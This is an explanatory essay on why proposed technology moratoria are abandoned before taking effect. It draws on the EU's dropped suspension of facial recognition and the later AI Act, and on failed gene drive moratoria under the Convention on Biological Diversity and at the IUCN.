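# Why proposed technology moratoria are abandoned before they take effect

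## What a moratorium is and the stages at which one can fail

A moratorium is a suspension of an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could give debtors more time to pay. It now applies to activities as varied as whaling, nuclear tests and experiments on embryos. Governments, treaty bodies, scientists and companies have often proposed moratoria on new technologies, but many never took effect. Officials cut some from drafts, others were voted down, and states adopted others but failed to ratify them.

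In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria, having found no earlier study that drew on more than two. They argue that anyone who writes a moratorium has to settle its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its termination conditions (when it ends). A moratorium can end on a set date, after an event such as global warming passing 2.5 degrees, or through a procedure such as a majority vote of the members at their annual meeting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long-term halt to advanced AI development that could end once humanity has justified confidence that further development will not cause a catastrophe. Unlike a set date, that condition requires someone to judge when it has been met.

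### Bans, voluntary pauses, funding pauses and de facto moratoria

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no built-in end. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by advisers to the US president, proposed both a ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research.

In practice, moratoria and bans can be hard to tell apart. A moratorium amounts to a ban if the conditions for lifting it are so strict or vague that nobody could meet them, according to *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, SRM360's guide to restrictions on solar radiation modification (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, that the word sometimes just means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Bans on digital technologies, meanwhile, rarely amount to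 complete prohibitions, as *An anatomy of digital technology bans* points out.

In a voluntary pause, the people who carry out an activity agree to stop without being legally required to. After scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, President Clinton asked researchers not to clone humans until a national commission had studied the matter. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, agreed in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*. In arms control, "moratorium" ordinarily means a voluntary pause. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, defines it as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities.

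In a funding pause, a government withholds its own money for research but leaves privately funded work legal. In 1988 a US health official withheld federal money for transplanting fetal tissue into patients with Parkinson's disease until a panel had answered ten questions. Such a pause may not stop the research. Work on in vitro fertilisation also went without federal money, but as Cook-Deegan recounts, private clinics continued it with patients' fees and donations, and Congress's technology office concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the work.

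That same research was under a de facto moratorium, a halt in practice that no rule orders. US regulations allowed federal money for in vitro fertilisation research only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. Around 1980 the board's budget went to a different commission and the board ceased to exist, so nobody could give the required approval. Successive health secretaries left it that way. In Cook-Deegan's account, they usually did so to spare the president a controversy.

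### Why people propose one

A moratorium is usually meant to gain time. The President's Council on Bioethics wanted four years for scientists to learn from animal studies whether cloned embryos offered anything that other cells did not, for the public to debate the issue, and for officials to write rules that also covered private laboratories. It also argued that people who favour the research have little reason to help regulate it until it is halted and they need rules to resume. Withholding federal funds would not create that pressure, because it would not stop private laboratories.

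A moratorium also suits people who disagree about what should come after it. Of the Council's 17 members, seven would have permitted cloning for research under regulation, seven would have banned it, and only three preferred a moratorium on its merits. Even so, a moratorium was part of the first of the two proposals that members backed. The 2001 Los Angeles Times opinion article *Stop, Think, but Don’t Ban Cloning* had similarly advised senators who found a permanent ban too strong to amend it into a pause of five or ten years.

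Herzog and Parson sort these motives into three types. Risk-management moratoria allow time to assess a poorly understood danger. Principled-conflict moratoria are partial victories for people who think the activity is wrong whatever its risks. Bargaining moratoria stop each side from doing something provocative while they negotiate, as when nuclear powers suspend tests during treaty talks. Five of their twelve cases mix the motives, which can divide supporters. People worried about laboratory accidents will accept good safety rules as a reason to resume, but people who object on principle will not, so an alliance that could agree on the word "moratorium" may split over its scope and when it should end.

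People who accept the general case for pausing do not apply it to every technology. *The Science and Politics of Moratoria* was written by a scientist who signed a call for a moratorium on solar geoengineering but opposed one on deep-sea mining, partly because an international authority already governs the seabed, while solar geoengineering has no equivalent.

Environmental proposals also often rest on the precautionary principle. Its most widely recognised wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Precautionary Approach* presents alongside similar language from the convention's own preamble. When an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection. *The Precautionary Principle*, a guide from the think tank IISD, acknowledges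 that states do not share a uniform understanding of what the principle means. The principle answers the objection that nobody has proved the harm, but it does not settle whether the right protection is a halt, and it gives little guidance when halting is also dangerous. Herzog and Parson expect this problem with climate engineering, which includes both reflecting sunlight and removing carbon dioxide from the air, because a cautious person has to weigh the risks of the intervention against the risks of the warming it might limit.

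### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge made the best-known argument about the timing of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. They learn about the harms later, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

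In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson explains why a technology is hard to control once its harms are visible. An innovation's benefits tend to come at once and go to identifiable buyers and firms, while its harms tend to come late and be spread thinly across everybody. By the time the harms appear, a constituency has formed that depends on the technology and defends it. Countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

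A moratorium is an attempt to keep a technology at an early stage until people understand it better. It can only work if knowledge grows while the activity is paused. This was possible in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different species. The main fear was that organisms would escape from laboratories, and biologists could study containment without running the experiments they feared. Learning about the risks of climate engineering, however, requires outdoor trials, and a small trial differs from full use only in degree. Whoever writes the moratorium must therefore draw a line on a continuous scale, and it is not clear whether to measure area, duration, the mass of material released or the effect on sunlight. Herzog and Parson observed in 2016 that several years of scientific discussion had not advanced the question.

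Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless, and his remedies included keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and limiting how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched. Parson finds the record of the following decades better than the starkest version of the dilemma would predict. Regulators caught up with many pollutants because chemists already understood how those pollutants caused damage. Scientific research is also comparatively easy to pause, since public agencies pay for much of it and the researchers form small, tightly connected networks.

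Parson's hard cases include technologies whose single name covers a loose bundle of methods, such as artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and climate engineering. A rule aimed at the name is likely to cover too much or too little, and small technical advances escape it. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines the late half of the dilemma for AI, namely whether governments that came to see further development as an unacceptable risk would still be able to restrict it.

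### From draft to renewal

A formal moratorium can pass through six stages: draft, formal proposal, adoption, entry into force, enforcement and renewal. Voluntary pauses skip some of them. People can abandon a moratorium at any stage, but one that ends because its conditions have been met has succeeded, whether permission, regulation or a permanent ban follows.

At the draft stage, a moratorium is abandoned when an official proposes it in a working paper, colleagues and other departments comment, and the next version omits it. Outsiders learn of this only if somebody leaks or publishes the earlier text. Many drafts are also too vague for anyone to say what they would suspend. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, some of which existed only as draft documents or oral testimony. An author of one text on their list told them that it did not propose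 a moratorium.

A formal proposal is a bill before a legislature or a motion before a treaty meeting. Its sponsors may withdraw it when they see it will lose, or a committee may let it die without a vote. SRM360's map of proposed bans on solar geoengineering in the United States separates bills that are pending, have passed one chamber, have died or have become law. Between 2023 and July 2026, such proposals appeared in 37 states and at the federal level, but this count does not show how many places restrict geoengineering.

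Adoption requires a majority or, under a consensus rule, the absence of any formal objection. A proposal can be defeated at this stage even if it has wide support. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to outlaw the cloning of children, yet attempts in 1998 and in 2001–2002 both failed because members could not agree on whether to stop cloning for research as well. A proposal can also be diluted, which is harder to spot. The text passes, but it only invites states to consider stopping when it might have obliged them to stop. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted such a text on geoengineering in 2010, and SRM360 knows of no country that has acted on the invitation.

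An adopted treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, and its negotiators decide how many ratifications that takes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is a ban rather than a moratorium but enters into force the same way, must be ratified by all 44 states that had nuclear technology. Twenty years later, Herzog and Parson counted eight that had not ratified. A high threshold can also block a treaty that permits an activity. In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty states unanimously adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Every original party had to ratify it, so it failed when Australia and France announced the next year that they would not.

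A rule can still fail in enforcement after it takes effect. Exemptions may cover most of what people want to do, or an authority may miss its promised deadline for permanent rules and face applicants who want to start anyway. Open defiance seems to be the smaller problem, at least in research. Cook-Deegan found that scientists mostly respected the constraints he studied and that the breaches came from isolated individuals.

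A moratorium with an end date lapses unless it is renewed. The Clinton administration's draft cloning bill would have expired after five years, with a commission's report due about six months earlier to inform Congress's decision on renewal. A short term can also cause the same dispute to recur indefinitely. After Congress moved its restrictions on embryo and fetal research into the annual spending bill in 1995, members fought over them every year, which helped to delay the budgets for health, labour and education.

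At any of these points, officials may replace the moratorium with case-by-case review. Cook-Deegan favoured review because he thought nobody could foresee the uses of a new technology well enough to write a good prohibition. His example was a technique for women with diseased mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Doctors would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg so that her child would escape the disease. German law, written to prohibit inherited genetic changes in general, very probably made this a crime. The US committee on recombinant DNA had said only that it would not consider such proposals "at present", and could change that policy simply by announcing it. But review lets the activity proceed one approval at a time. It also removes the incentive that the President's Council valued, because researchers who can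 already apply for permission have less need of new rules.

### The selection problem

Several disputes show these stages at work:

- The European Union planned a suspension of facial recognition in public places and dropped it.
- Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity divided over gene drives, genetic changes built to spread through wild populations because more than the usual half of offspring inherit them.
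- Governments have negotiated over several texts to restrict geoengineering, which their sponsors withdrew or which never came into force.
- Pauses on gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties, ran into disputes about what the term covers.
- Companies have resisted moratoria on seabed mining and on new data centres.
- Since 2023 there have been repeated calls to pause or slow frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day.

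Such cases are easy to collect because they failed publicly, while successful restraint often attracts little attention. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and the collapse of arms control but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb. Observers tend to dismiss such cases afterwards by supposing that the technology would never have worked. Most of Maas's examples are cancelled projects and few involved a formal moratorium, so they are better evidence about restraint in general than about moratoria.

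The imbalance makes it hard to identify what causes failure. Suppose that industry lobbied against eighteen of twenty moratoria that failed, and also against eighteen of twenty that took effect. Someone who studied only the failures might conclude that lobbying caused them, although it was equally common among the moratoria that took effect. Herzog and Parson's study has the opposite gap. It includes only moratoria that were enacted, formally or in practice, so its twelve cases cannot explain why other proposals failed earlier. Some failures are also harder to find than others, since a deleted paragraph may leave no public record, unlike a lost vote. The documents of a single case can show who objected and which rule gave the objection its force, but only a comparison with moratoria that took effect can show whether that obstacle usually defeats a moratorium.

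## How the European Union dropped its plan to suspend facial recognition

For about a month in the winter of 2019–2020, the European Commission's drafts listed a suspension of facial recognition as a policy option. Officials removed it before any minister or member of parliament could vote on it. The public learned of the removal because journalists had obtained the drafts.

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a template and compares it with stored templates. An automated border gate compares one traveller with one passport photograph. The Commission's idea concerned a different use, in which cameras capture many people at a distance and software searches for each of them in a database. EU law calls this remote biometric identification, a term that also covers recognising people by their walk or voice. The Commission described it as the most intrusive form of facial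 recognition in *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), a set of questions and answers for the public.

### What the leaked draft contained

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. It often first publishes a white paper, a non-binding document that sets out ideas for consultation. On 17 January 2020, a draft of its white paper on artificial intelligence reached the press. As Stolton reported in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, one idea in the draft was a "time-limited ban" on private and public use of facial recognition in public spaces. The ban would have lasted, for example, three to five years, so that the Commission could develop a sound way to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks.

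The ban was never the Commission's preferred option. The draft listed five:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- rules for public authorities and for facial recognition
- binding requirements for high-risk uses
- changes to safety and liability law
- supervision by national authorities

The suspension was one possibility within the second option, and the Commission named a combination of the last three options as the most likely outcome. It also argued against the ban in the same document, calling it "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". The Financial Times quoted that passage in a report that The Irish Times ran as *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* quotes another passage, which shows that the Commission wanted to start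 by fully applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Gasparotti and Harta (2020), two analysts at the think tank cep, pointed out in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* that, contrary to the headlines at the time, the Commission itself discouraged the ban. They shared the Commission's worry about innovation, since companies from outside the EU already dominated the market and a complete ban might hold back European developers further.

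In the draft, the Commission wanted to consider exceptions for research and for "security purposes", but it did not define security. If the security exception had covered the police, the ban would have applied mainly to shops, stadiums and other private users. A narrower exception would have allowed the ban to stop projects that governments were already preparing. Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was planning a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance. The Commission dropped the idea without settling how broad the exception would be.

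### The deletion

Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* dates the change most closely. Agence Europe read a version of the white paper dated 21 January, four days after the leak, and found no moratorium in it. The proposed obligations for public administrations were also gone, so officials had removed the whole second option, not just the part about facial recognition. They had added a warning that the rules should not be overly prescriptive, especially for small companies. Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* reports that the new draft called only for clear criteria about whom to identify when personal data was used for mass surveillance. The wider public learned of the change on 30 January from Reuters' *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas*, and the Commission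 published the final white paper on 19 February.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) linked the decision to concerns that stakeholders raised immediately after the leak. That is possible, but four days is very little time for lobbying to work. The leaked text dated from December, so officials may well have been revising it before outsiders read it. No public document shows who removed the paragraph, or why.

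The Financial Times report gives the fullest account of why the plan was dropped, based on unnamed people close to the discussions. One said that the ban was popular with civil rights campaigners but that "the security community is against the ban because they think it's a good tool". Another, who knew the earlier draft, said that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the proposal. Both statements may be true, but they suggest different explanations. If no department had taken up the ban, it could have been dropped without powerful opposition. The Commission declined to comment.

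The US government also applied pressure, publishing its own guidelines for AI regulation that January and urging Europe to avoid aggressive approaches. Technology companies disagreed about a ban. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared it to using a cleaver where a scalpel was needed, while Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, voiced support for it.

Shortly before the Commission published the white paper, Margrethe Vestager, its executive vice-president for digital policy, told reporters that the GDPR already "would say 'don't use it', because you cannot get consent" (The Next Web, *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief*, 2020). She explained that the Commission would use the paper to say, in "very lawyered up language", that Europe should pause and work out whether any circumstances justified the technology. On this account, a moratorium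 was unnecessary because existing law already had much the same effect.

In its published white paper, the European Commission wrote that EU law prohibits processing biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions. It classed remote biometric identification as high-risk in every case, so that requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight would always apply. Instead of a suspension, it promised a "broad European debate" about which circumstances, if any, might justify using the technology in public places.

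Vestager's argument has a gap, because the GDPR does not apply to police forces investigating crime. They are instead covered by the Law Enforcement Directive, which does not depend on consent and lets police process biometric data when this is strictly necessary, authorised by law and subject to safeguards. Britain's data protection regulator had already accepted police use on grounds of strict necessity. Vestager also said that member states could make their own decisions in the meantime, so she was proposing to pause EU legislation, not the use of cameras. In *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?*, written for the campaign group Liberties, Reich concluded that police across Europe would increasingly use the technology however they saw fit.

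### From a suspension to a partial ban

In June 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU institutions on privacy, backed a moratorium even though the Commission had dropped the idea. The moratorium it supported was broader than the one in the December draft, covering automated recognition of gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and typing patterns as well as faces (EDPS, 2020). Instead of running for a fixed term, it would last until the EU and its member states had every appropriate safeguard in place, including a comprehensive legal framework.

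Part of the supervisor's argument, like Collingridge's, was about entrenchment. Once a city has installed the cameras and databases, officials can easily use them for new purposes. Some people were already suggesting that such systems could check mask-wearing and social distancing during the pandemic.

The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Slides in a Council of the EU document that year described the Act's prohibitions as "deliberately narrow", so that they would remain proportionate and not hinder innovation.

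Two months later the supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces (*EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, 2021). The heads of the two bodies said that remote identification meant "the end of anonymity in those places", as Computer Weekly reported. The supervisor had earlier backed a moratorium until a legal framework existed. That made less sense once the Commission had proposed a framework that allowed what the two bodies wanted to stop.

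Neither body has a vote on EU laws, which Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have to agree on. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position in favour of a full ban on live biometric surveillance in public, but governments wanted exceptions for law enforcement. By November, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, Parliament was seriously considering limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the Act. The two sides reached a deal in December after three days of talks. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* reports that the deal departed from Parliament's full ban.

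At this point, the governments that run Europe's police forces were negotiating restrictions on their own agencies. Unlike companies, which have to persuade lawmakers to change a proposed rule, these governments are themselves lawmakers in the Council, and the Act could not pass without enough of them. Parliament wanted other prohibitions in the same law and could trade one against another. The negotiations produced an exemption for police, whose surveillance had most alarmed campaigners.

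### What the AI Act forbids

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of the Act. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, it applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. Real time includes any processing without significant delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by briefly holding back the images. A public place can be privately owned and can charge for entry.

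The ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. It does not cover a shop that scans customers for its own purposes, although the GDPR and the Act's high-risk rules restrict that. It also does not cover searches of recorded footage or checks that a person is who they claim to be. The Act as a whole excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Even when all four conditions hold, police may use live identification for three purposes:

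- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in a crime on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions apply only if a member state passes a law that says which of them it adopts and for which crimes. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. A match alone cannot justify an arrest, and two qualified people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it. Outside terrorist threats, the police may look only for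 specific individuals. A country that passes no law allowing the exceptions has a complete ban on live police use, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* advises campaigners that governments can extend the ban to private users.

Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to restraint. The Future of Privacy Forum regards the overlapping conditions as a deliberate attempt to make lawful use very rare. A contribution to a Verfassungsblog debate on the Act and security law argues that the exceptions may legitimise live identification of people who are not formally suspects but whom the police have "targeted", a vague word. It also points out that many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had no specific national law on police use of biometric data and had copied the directive's general wording. Whether the Act restrains police depends largely on what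 they would have done without it. The exceptions allow more than before if courts would have held that such general wording could not justify live recognition. But if forces were going to use it anyway, as Reich expected, they are now constrained by the need for a national law and a judge's approval.

Recorded footage falls under looser rules than live footage. Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires police who search recordings for a suspect to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The article forbids searches without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police can record first and search later, so a passer-by's level of protection depends on where the law draws the line between live and retrospective use.

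The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. A year after the ban began to apply, nobody had announced any enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions, according to another part of the Future of Privacy Forum's series. This might reflect compliance, but the Forum also describes enforcement power as highly scattered among national authorities.

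The Act's rules on recorded footage were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the law took effect, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk biometric systems. As of December 2026, the Act restricts live police use of facial recognition, but searches of recordings still depend on the older directive and national law.

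### Company pauses and bills in the United States

In the United States, during the June 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, and hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. Five months earlier, its president had argued against a ban in Europe.

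These promises took effect at once because each company could decide alone, but they bound nobody else. Clearview AI, which lets police search billions of photographs collected from the internet, continued to sell its service. Amazon also made an exemption, much like the first of the EU's, for organisations that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. When the year ended without a federal law, Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice.

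Democratic members of the US Congress meanwhile introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in 2020, and again in 2021 and 2023. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology until Congress expressly allowed it, and would have withheld some grants from states and cities whose police kept using it. The bill never left committee. Its supporters had a complete text and named sponsors, which the European idea lacked, but they had no way to force a vote. In Europe, the Commission's later proposal for the AI Act brought the subject before Parliament and the Council, which could not pass the act without settling it.

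### Which explanation fits

Pressure from police and security services explains the final law better than it explains why the Commission dropped the ban in January 2020. The evidence for 2020 is one unnamed person's description of what the security community thought. The draft already considered a security exemption, so the Commission could have met that objection by writing the exemption broadly, but it dropped the ban for private users as well. The evidence is much stronger for 2023, when governments openly sought and won police exceptions that Parliament opposed.

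The fear of hampering innovation is better documented, because the Commission put it in writing before the leak. That fear explains why officials disliked the ban, but it cannot by itself explain why they removed it in January, since the December text already contained both the ban and the worry about innovation.

The Commission most likely dropped the ban while narrowing its list of options. It had already said which options it was likely to choose, its departments had reportedly not discussed the ban seriously, and the rest of the section containing the ban was deleted too. No commissioner or government had publicly committed to the ban, so nobody suffered a public defeat when it was removed. Concern about innovation had probably kept support for it weak, and opposition from the security services gave officials another reason not to keep it. Because the leak made a tentative option look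 like a plan, its removal looked like a larger reversal than it was.

Even the Commission's support might not have been enough. An EU-wide suspension would have needed legislation, and the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect almost four years after the Act was proposed. A short, separate law might have moved faster. A suspension drafted in December 2019 and enacted through the AI Act would have begun in February 2025, after the three to five years that its drafters wanted for study had already passed.

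## How voting rules and divided members stopped moratoria on gene drives

The European suspension was dropped from a draft before anyone could vote on it. Proposed moratoria on gene drives got further. Campaigners proposed them to nearly all the world's governments in 2016 and 2018, and to one of the largest associations of conservation bodies in 2025. The governments decide by consensus, so even a minority of states could keep a moratorium out of the text. The conservation bodies decide by majority vote, and they narrowly rejected the moratorium.

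### How a gene drive spreads

An animal that reproduces sexually carries two copies of each gene and passes on one, so each of its offspring has a 50% chance of inheriting a given copy. A gene drive raises those odds. The drives in dispute use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Scientists insert the change they want to spread, along with instructions for making an enzyme that cuts DNA. In an animal with one altered chromosome, the enzyme cuts the other chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the altered one. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the copying happens again in each of them. A few released insects could in principle change a whole population, even if the change harms the insects.

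Malaria researchers want to use gene drives on mosquitoes. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* describes how Andrea Crisanti's team at Imperial College London is working on *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria in Africa. Their drive spreads mutations that make females infertile, which could shrink the population until it no longer sustained transmission. Because the mosquitoes would spread the change themselves, it could reach places that clinics and bed nets do not. The project, Target Malaria, had attracted tens of millions of dollars by 2016 and hoped to start field trials in Africa as early as 2024. Other groups were working on drives against island rodents.

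The ability to spread is also the main danger, because a drive that works as intended can cross a border without the neighbouring country's permission and is hard to recall. In 2016 each country could regulate research and trials on its own territory, but no international framework dealt specifically with gene drives. In a report that year, the US National Academies pointed to the Convention on Biological Diversity as one treaty that might fill the gap, although the United States is not a party to it.

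### Cancún, 2016

When the Convention's parties met in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016, a coalition of environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth and the International Center for Technology Assessment, asked them for a moratorium on both field trials and laboratory research. The groups argued that an accidental release would be too serious to risk before safeguards and international rules were in place. ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that also backed a moratorium, saw the Convention as the right place to start governing gene drives.

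Crisanti feared that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that it would also stop the research that governments needed to judge the risks. For example, scientists were using laboratory worms to test whether they could confine a drive to one area. His objection was strong against this proposal, which covered laboratory work, but a moratorium on releases alone would have allowed the worm experiments to continue.

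Some countries liked the idea of a moratorium, but the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity did not adopt one. Their decision, *Synthetic biology*, reaffirmed an earlier call for a precautionary approach to synthetic biology, the broader field of redesigning organisms, and added that earlier language "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives". Kevin Esvelt, an MIT researcher who works on gene drives, had opposed the moratorium but wanted something else from the meeting, such as a compulsory public register of gene drive projects. He did not get it, and called the outcome "a victory for the status quo".

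### Sharm el-Sheikh, 2018

Campaigners returned two years later, when the parties met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. They wanted "an immediate and international halt to gene drive releases and experimentation", according to Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives*, an account by the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds. More than 100 researchers, Britain's Royal Society and the African Union replied that restrictive language would hold back valuable research. Reynolds reports that the parties rejected wording that would have resembled a moratorium, at the urging of African states.

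African governments had particular influence in the debate over gene drives because most malaria deaths occur in Africa and Target Malaria planned its trials there. Africans therefore stood to gain most from the technology and would also have faced its risks first. Other governments could hardly insist on a moratorium to protect countries that did not want one.

The parties adopted a set of conditions instead. GMWatch (2018), a campaign site critical of genetic engineering, reproduced the central paragraph, which calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and "to only consider introducing" gene drive organisms once they have a scientific assessment of the risks of that particular release and measures to manage them. Where appropriate, governments should also first obtain the consent, approval or involvement of communities that the release might affect. The parties also recognised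 that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers a release and that specific guidance might help (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018).

Both sides could read the decision as a success. Jim Thomas of ETC Group told Nature, as The Scientist reported, that it was "not a formal moratorium" but was very cautious and mentioned the risks of gene drives without their supposed benefits. GMWatch also expected a delay in practice, because the parties had set up an expert group on risk assessment and formal guidance would take years to write. Others read the decision as permission to go ahead, because it sets out what a government should do before a release and does not rule one out.

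The wording supports both readings, because campaigners could point to the word "only" and researchers to conditions that a careful project might expect to meet anyway. Thomas's point about benefits holds for the passages on gene drives but not for the whole decision. Elsewhere in the 2018 text, also entitled *Synthetic biology*, the parties recognised that the wider field has "potential benefits and potential adverse effects".

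The decision leaves its application largely to each government. The parties "call upon" governments but do not oblige them, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide whether it needs a community's consent. No international body has to confirm that the conditions are met. Reynolds also notes that the passage on gene drives does not mention risks that cross borders. The passage therefore gives neighboring countries no say in a release, although spread across borders was the main reason for taking the subject to a treaty body.

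GMWatch was right that the guidance would be slow. Inter Press Service's *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024) describes experts presenting voluntary guidance on gene drive organisms, focused on mosquitoes, in May 2024, more than five years after Sharm el-Sheikh. Target Malaria had once hoped to begin its trials that year.

### How a consensus rule empowers a few

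In practice, the Convention's parties decide by consensus. Silence counts as agreement, so a text can pass without every state's support, but a state that objects can hold it up.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–28 November 2018* (2018) recorded an example from the same conference in Egypt, in negotiations over safeguards in biodiversity finance. The draft stressed the importance of Indigenous peoples' rights over their traditional territories. Brazil objected, and the president postponed adoption for four days. Brazil then asked to delete the words "land and waters", and Bolivia and Costa Rica refused. Instead of calling a vote, the president invited Brazil to propose new wording. The European Union suggested a qualification, and the conference adopted a weaker text for all 196 parties, which recognised those rights "in accordance with national legislation".

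A simple calculation shows how demanding unanimity is. Suppose that each of the 196 parties would accept a certain text with probability 0.99, and that each decides independently of the others. The probability that they all accept is

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (196 times) = 0.99^196 ≈ 0.14.

Each state is almost certain to agree, but on average two object, so a text that needs every state's consent fails about six times out of seven. For an even chance of adoption, each state would have to accept with a probability of about 0.9965. Under a two-thirds majority, the same text would pass almost every time.

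It is unrealistic to assume that states decide independently, because they negotiate in groups such as the African Group and the European Union, follow their allies and dislike being the only one to object. This makes adoption more likely than 14%. If the 196 parties behaved like ten blocs, each accepting with probability 0.99, the chance of adoption would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. If they all moved together, it would be 99%. But dependence can also lower the chance of unanimity, even to zero, when the wording that satisfies one group is what another cannot accept.

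The assumption that every party is equally likely to accept is also unrealistic, and for gene drives this matters more. The chance that everyone accepts cannot exceed the chance that the most reluctant party accepts. If one state had a 10% chance of agreeing to a moratorium, the text would have at most a 10% chance of being adopted, however keen the other 195 were. In 2018 the reluctant parties were a large, organised group with a clear reason to refuse.

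Under a consensus rule, negotiators adjust the text until nobody objects, so the parties adopt most of what they negotiate. The rule affects the wording, which tends to include verbs such as "calls upon" and phrases such as "where appropriate".

It is unclear whether the consensus rule defeated the moratorium or too few states wanted one. If all 54 African states had opposed a moratorium and every other state had supported it, it would have passed a two-thirds vote by 142 to 54, but the African states could still have blocked it under consensus. Nobody counted the actual supporters, because the consensus rule made a count unnecessary. In 2016 only "some countries" were in favour, so a moratorium might have failed under majority voting as well.

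The consensus rule favors the status quo. No treaty forbade gene drive releases, so without an agreement, governments remained free to permit them. Restrictions can still pass under this rule. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed on a halt to sterile-seed technology in 2000 and on a text about geoengineering in 2010.

### Two motions in Abu Dhabi, 2025

In October 2025 the dispute moved to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species. Its members include states, government agencies, non-governmental groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. They vote at a congress every few years on resolutions that guide conservation practice but do not bind governments.

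No single member can block an IUCN motion, but a motion needs a majority in each of two groups, whose votes are counted separately (IUCN, 2025). One group is Category A, which represents states. The other combines categories B and C, which hold the non-governmental and Indigenous organisations. If 60 governmental members voted for a motion and 61 against, it would fail even if every member in categories B and C supported it.

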